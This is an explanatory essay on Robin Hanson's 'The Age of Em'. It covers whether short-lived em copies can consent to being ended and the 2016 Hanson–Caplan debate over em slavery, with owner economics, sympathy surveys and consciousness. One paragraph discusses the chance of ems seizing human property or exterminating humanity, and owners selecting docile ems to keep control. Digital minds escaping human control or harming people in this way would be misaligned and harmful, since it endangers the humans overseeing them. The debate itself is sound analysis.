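The computer scientist Lance Fortnow doubted that ems would be so comfortable with this, writing in a 2016 review on Computational Complexity that if ems are just human emulations, "they may not want a short life". Someone who appears to be Hanson replied there that he was relying on "cultural adaptation" more than on rationality. If ems have to learn from their culture to accept a short life, the first generations may not accept it, even though they would be making spurs too.

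### What the original can agree to

Nadia consents before the copying, but the spur has to do the work and face the ending. Hanson's procedure partly deals with this by saying that an em that starts a copying should be willing to take on any of the resulting roles, so Nadia has to agree knowing she may find herself doing the audit.

That makes Nadia's agreement much better than one made on behalf of a stranger. The spur remembers giving it, and had the same values and information at the time. If the spur complains that Nadia committed its afternoon to this work, she can say that it agreed too. This seems good enough for an hour of dull accounts. People generally think they should keep a promise they made that morning, even when the work turns out to be tedious.

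Nadia's agreement is much less convincing as permission to end the spur. A patient who signs a consent form in the morning can still refuse the operation in the afternoon, and most people would think it monstrous to operate anyway. The spur accepted its ending before the copying, but it now knows which role it got, and after an hour it may want to live. The client also has an interest in ending the spur, because the accounts stay secret only if the spur doesn't talk, but isolating the spur would protect the secret too.

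A lack of protest wouldn't prove much either. As Reason notes, spurs get only the energy and computing time their task requires, so a rebel would have little chance to work out how to survive. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, but that doesn't help an em that wants to continue. He also imagines waking archived copies to offer them new roles. A copy that refused might then retire or end, depending on what it had agreed to before going into storage.

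Employers could also make it easier to get an em's agreement by choosing when to copy it. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander describes an em that takes a holiday every day while a thousand new copies of it work for 24 hours and then end. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work happy, yet 99.9% of the ems are at work at any moment. The original can sincerely say that its life is wonderful, but it has never experienced the kind of workday it is agreeing to.

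An employer could ask each spur again at the end of its task and let it retire if it preferred. One slow retirement costs very little, but there are many spurs. If all 24,000 spurs that a single machine produces in a day retired at human speed, they would need as much hardware as 24 working ems. At a thousandth of human speed they would need only 2.4% of what one worker uses, but each would then experience about 17 more hours in an era lasting two years. If Hanson is right about how ems feel, few spurs would take the offer and employers could easily afford it, and the cost would become serious only if many spurs wanted to live.

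## Would ems be slaves? Hanson against Caplan in 2016

Bryan Caplan is a libertarian economist at George Mason University and, by his own account, Hanson's best friend. In June 2016 Caplan published a long and mostly hostile review of *The Age of Em*. He came to predict that humans would own most ems, threaten them with pain and choose to copy people who wouldn't resist. He also hoped the age of em would come, because he didn't believe ems would feel anything.

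### Pain and "robot-like" workers

Hanson inferred from modern workplaces that em employers would seldom use pain. Caplan argued that employers avoid it today because free workers would quit, and that an owner whose workers can't quit doesn't have that problem. He also asked why developers, who would copy only a tiny sample of humanity, wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If they did, Hanson's comparisons with ordinary people would mostly fail.

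Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, "I was careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves." He had claimed only that there was no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves. He argued that most people in history weren't slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seemed useful only for the most routine physical work. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive, and asked who believed that torture would make them more productive in the long run. Caplan answered, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that."

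Caplan's main example was the Soviet nuclear programme. Stalin's top scientists couldn't flee, worked "in the shadow of death" and soon produced a bomb. Caplan granted that slaves in Soviet and Nazi camps usually produced little, but said the camps existed to crush enemies, not to maximise output. The Soviet programme shows that people can do brilliant work under threat of execution, but not that the threat helped, since American scientists had built a bomb four years earlier without such a threat.

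Like Caplan, who expected robot-like workers, Scott Alexander predicted that employers would keep ems "lobotomized and drugged" until they were effectively inhuman. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that much of what looks like wasted time is useful. Breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. He added that Alexander, a psychiatrist who also wrote long essays, was the sort of person an em economy would copy without altering him. Hanson's argument is a good reason to expect early ems to stay recognisably human, but it doesn't show that they would be free, because an owner could allow breaks and love affairs for the same reasons.

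### Five random pages

Caplan said that if owners copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson wrote that he couldn't see how the ems' docility would affect most of those details, such as the size of em cities or the frequent use of spurs. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew the pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and decided that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

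Hanson did his own count of Caplan's disagreements in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Caplan had commented on 23 passages. Hanson set aside four, two that Caplan had misread, one where the dispute was about a word, and one that Caplan had said he couldn't judge. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Hanson traced six of those disagreements to Caplan imagining ems as robot-like, and without them the figure would be 31%. He traced two more to Caplan's assumption that "Humans own ems, ems own nothing". Removing those as well leaves four disagreements, or about 21%.

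The audit covered too few pages to measure the book's accuracy, but it showed that most of the dispute came from the premises that ems would be docile and that humans would own them. Hanson asked Caplan for supporting citations and for examples of highly productive workers who fit Caplan's description. Caplan pointed him to the literature on the economics of slavery.

### Four ways to control a worker

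Hanson read some of that literature and summarised it in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. He treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which people can divide up in four ways.

Under full control, an owner holds all three rights and uses threats to make people do specific tasks they dislike, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Under mixed control, workers decide many details of the job, are seldom hurt deliberately, and keep some income or status, so a slave might eventually buy freedom. Hanson says free people sell much the same rights when they take a traditional job, and differ mainly in how easily they can change jobs. Under debt, workers owe a fixed sum or a share of their earnings but are otherwise mostly free. Under ransom, workers and their associates buy the rights back, often with borrowed money.

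Full control works best when an owner can say exactly what to do and check that it gets done. In a complex job, workers know things the owner doesn't and can do badly in many ways without getting caught. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he expects full control only in some parts of the economy. Elsewhere, owners could use mixed control or debt. Hanson writes that "debt should be good enough," and he doubts that owners would gain much over employers and lenders who deal with free ems, because slavery hurts motivation.

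Hanson admits that monitoring workers and preventing escape would both get easier, which favours slavery. He also points out that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved even one productive em, its copies could fill a whole slave sector, even if most ems refused to be slaves. His forecast depends on slavery being less efficient than the alternatives.

In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the historian Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected some of Hanson's history, though he said he had no idea what an em was. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the US South, but Hansen said the share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also said that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies, but in some interviews with former slaves as many as 10% reported a white father. Hansen knew of no historian who equated indentured servitude with slavery, as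 Hanson seemed to. Hansen also pointed out that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed slave purchases.

Two of these corrections matter for ems. South Carolina shows that slaves can make up most of a population where the work suits slavery. The history of credit is more awkward for Hanson, who lists better credit markets among the things that discourage slavery today. Credit can help a slave buy freedom, but in the South it also helped people buy slaves.

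### Caplan's five steps

Hanson still couldn't find a reason to think that all ems would be slaves. In *Slavery in the Age of Em* (July 2016), Caplan said his actual view was that a large majority probably would be, with little human personality. He gave five steps:

1. Most humans won't see ems as human, so their legal systems won't either.
2. Humans will at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers they will follow self-interest, and slavery will be one of the options.
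3. Morals and law aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is poor information about their ability, especially if owners can choose docile people.
4. Copying provides that information. An owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten all the others with horrible pain if they do less.
5. Human control will last, because kindness gets more expensive as the em economy grows and docile ems are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

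Hanson answered the opening steps in *Caplan Debate Status*. He argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect good treatment as ems, or somebody kills them against their will. This is a strong reply about the very first ems, since a successful professional has no reason to die to become someone's property. But volunteers can be wrong about what will happen to them, and nobody needs another volunteer to copy a scan once it exists. Hanson also expects destructive scans of "the most promising young children" to follow soon, and a young child can't give the consent his argument depends on.

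Caplan's point about information also explains why slave owners in the past often added rewards to their threats. An owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish people for missing targets they couldn't meet. An owner who threatened to execute all slaves below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of them. With copies, the owner could set the quota at a level that the same mind has already reached.

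Peter McCluskey objected in a comment that this works only if tasks stay fairly uniform. If a human checked on typical ems once a day, three or four years would pass for the ems between checks, about as long as owners once waited to hear from ships on the longest voyages. Owners could hire em overseers, but McCluskey expected em managers to feel for their workers as human managers do. Copying makes threats more accurate, but that alone doesn't make slavery the better arrangement, because better information would also help an employer of free ems, who could pay by results without guarding anyone.

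Hanson returned to productivity, as he had promised, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, written after he and Caplan argued over lunch. Caplan responded that docile slaves are more profitable because nobody has to spend resources frightening them. Hanson answered in a note added to his post that owners would value docility so much more than other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, which would make slavery expensive. He argued that if owners avoided that expense by choosing extremely docile workers, they would lose people who take the initiative or persuade others, so free workers would have the advantage either way.

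Caplan's argument depends on docility being valuable in skilled work too, and Hanson later offered some evidence against that. *Human Seems Low Dimensional* (2017) points out that a few top actors, musicians, athletes and writers already supply the whole world, and that their audiences can choose from everyone alive. These stars aren't extremely docile. However, they had to compete for fame as free people, and an owner choosing an accountant might care much less about charisma.

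Caplan also relied on docility to keep humans safe. In his review, he calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%, because so many em generations would pass in that time. But he expected owners to select ems that wouldn't try. In October 2016 the two debated at the Soho Forum, a debating society, whether robots would "eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages". Caplan reported afterwards that Hanson gave a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year, though Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Even a much lower risk would give owners a strong reason to select docile ems, whether or not docility reduced creativity.

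### Would people sympathise with ems?

In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tried to state Caplan's view well enough for Caplan to accept it. Caplan agreed that he saw sympathy, even between strangers, as a huge influence on society, and that without it, modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would as free workers, since a worker who can credibly threaten to quit keeps more of the gains. Hanson, however, thought owners had treated slaves in complex jobs better because it made them work better. Caplan accepted that for artisans, whose output was hard to judge, but thought owners treated domestic slaves well because they saw them every day. He added that overseers also saw field slaves every day, but that owners chose overseers who lacked sympathy.

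Caplan expected humans to treat ems worse than animals, more like videogame characters. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that someone is a machine. A reader objected that fiction is very weak evidence and described a story in which a person feels terrible guilt for hurting a Roomba-like robot that shrieks when damaged.

Hanson later offered better evidence, a 2007 survey in *Science* by Gray and colleagues. They had 2,400 people compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot. One factor, called "experience", explained 88% of the variation in the mental capacities people saw in the characters. It covered pain, pleasure, desire and consciousness, and correlated at 0.85 with wanting to avoid harming the character. The robot scored low, but Hanson thought this was because people assumed it lacked desires and feelings,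 and that an articulate em could quickly convince them it had both. He offered to bet $10,000 that an extended survey would show sympathy for fictional robots who behave like people.

Caplan (2017) declined, writing that even if people told a survey that ems were as human as anyone, their behaviour might not change, just as most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. Instead, he offered to bet that no country with more than ten million people would give an AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States wouldn't extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay Caplan up front, and Caplan would pay Hanson if either change happened while both men were alive.

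The survey supports Hanson's claim that people want to protect whatever they think can feel. Caplan denies that people would think ems can feel, and the survey doesn't show whether he is right. It also didn't test what people would give up to protect ems, though Hanson's argument depends on people voting for laws that would make their own investments less profitable.

### What an owner would gain

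One of Caplan's readers had employed a prisoner on work release and found that he was more productive when he came back as a free man. Another reader replied that the difference matters only if the lost output is worth more than the saving in wages. Hanson's argument concerns that saving, since he claims that low wages remove most of the profit from owning ems.

Suppose an em costs 100 a year to run and would earn 110 if free, equal to the value of what it produces. The owner has to pay the 100 anyway, so seizing the wage yields at most 10. The table shows what happens to that gain in four invented cases.

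| Case | Output | Running cost | Guarding cost | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave works as well as a free em, with no guarding | 110 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| The same output, with guarding | 110 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| Slave produces 10% less | 99 | 100 | 4 | −5 |
| Threats force 20% more output | 132 | 100 | 4 | 28 |

If slaves work no harder than free ems, Hanson is right, because the owner gains very little and a drop in output of about 5.5% would wipe out the gain left after guarding costs. But if threats raise output by 20%, the owner gains 28, almost three times what seizing the wage could ever yield. That profit comes from extra work, so low wages don't remove it.

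Competition would magnify the difference. In the last case, owners would keep adding slaves until the price of the slaves' work fell to about 79% of its old level, where the owners would just break even. A free em's output would then bring in only about 87, less than the cost of running the em. It would have to work harder, slow down or find other work. In an economy this close to subsistence, a modest advantage in productivity could determine whether most workers in a trade were slaves or free.

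It isn't clear where the extra 20% would come from. Free ems would already belong to the most productive clans, and spurs work for as long as they exist, so an owner couldn't gain much by cutting their leisure. Threats would have to get better work out of ems whose clans had outcompeted the others without threats. That seems possible for dull tasks that are easy to measure, but much less likely for management or research.

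The calculation also assumes that wages have already fallen. If the first ems each earned 1,000 a year and cost 100 to run, an owner could take 900 a year from each. Slavery would be most tempting at the beginning, when humans choose who gets copied and write the laws. Hanson's argument from low wages doesn't apply then, so he has to rely on volunteers and existing bans on slavery.

### If ems feel nothing

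Caplan called his own forecast "a great outcome" because humans would be rich and safe, and ems would experience "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". Threats could still work on such ems, since an accurate emulation would act as if it feared pain even if it felt none. But he also wrote that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish".

Caplan's doubts that ems would be conscious start from the fact that nobody can observe another mind directly. In an August 2016 post, he pointed out that a diary describes thoughts and feelings but has none, and that *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than most people do. He concluded that acting conscious isn't enough to show that something is conscious. Readers replied that nobody mistakes a book for a person, because a book can't hold a conversation. A diary also contains only the results of someone's thinking,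 whereas an emulation reproduces the processes behind them. Caplan's examples don't settle whether those processes would produce feelings on a computer.

Hanson thought that Caplan was making moral worth depend on which atoms a creature is made of. When Caplan asked him to score possible futures from 0 to 10, Hanson gave 2 to a future without any AI and 5 to one that reaches the em era. If biological humans died out a year into that era, he would still give that future 4.9. Caplan was horrified. Hanson protested that a loss of 0.1 is enormous when the whole future is at stake, but his scores make sense only if ems' lives count morally.

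Other critics agree with Hanson that ems would be conscious but are closer to Caplan on how people would treat them, so they see Caplan's forecast as a moral disaster. Steve Bowers, replying to Mazanec (2023) in the forum thread *Rigorously reasoned sociology of uploads*, wrote that using ems as "data slaves" seemed cruel.

### Willing slaves and poor free workers

One reader suggested that developers could avoid the disaster by copying people who enjoy servitude. Another answered that nobody can enjoy slavery, because the US Constitution defines it as involuntary servitude. The Thirteenth Amendment actually bans slavery and involuntary servitude separately, and the distinction matters because a willing slave, unlike a willing servant who is free, can't leave after a change of heart. Ems may work for centuries, so a change of heart is quite likely, and an owner could also sell a contented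 em to someone cruel. Choosing willing people makes ems less likely to resent their position at first, but it doesn't justify denying them a way out later.

Ems who own themselves might also be too poor to stop working. Singularity Weblog's *Robin Hanson Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise* compares deleting emulations that can't pay their storage fees to shooting tenants who can't pay the rent. On this view, an em that must work or stop existing is effectively a slave.

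The science writer Josh Storrs Hall, quoted on the website of *The Age of Em*, thought an em's life would be more like a graduate student's, with interesting work, expensive equipment and very little pay. But a graduate student who drops out goes on living, while an em has to pay to keep running. If an em costs 100 a year to run and earns 110, a month without work would use up about 8 of the 10 it could save in a year. It could run at a tenth of its usual speed and spend less than 1 that month, but it would then have only three days of its own time to look for a job.

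Hanson's remark about changing jobs suggests that we can tell poverty from slavery by whether the em can leave its employer. If many employers want the em and it can move its data to other hardware, it can leave a cruel boss, though it must still work. But if its employer owns the only hardware it can afford, or holds a debt it can never repay, it can't leave even a boss who tortures it, so being legally free does it little good.
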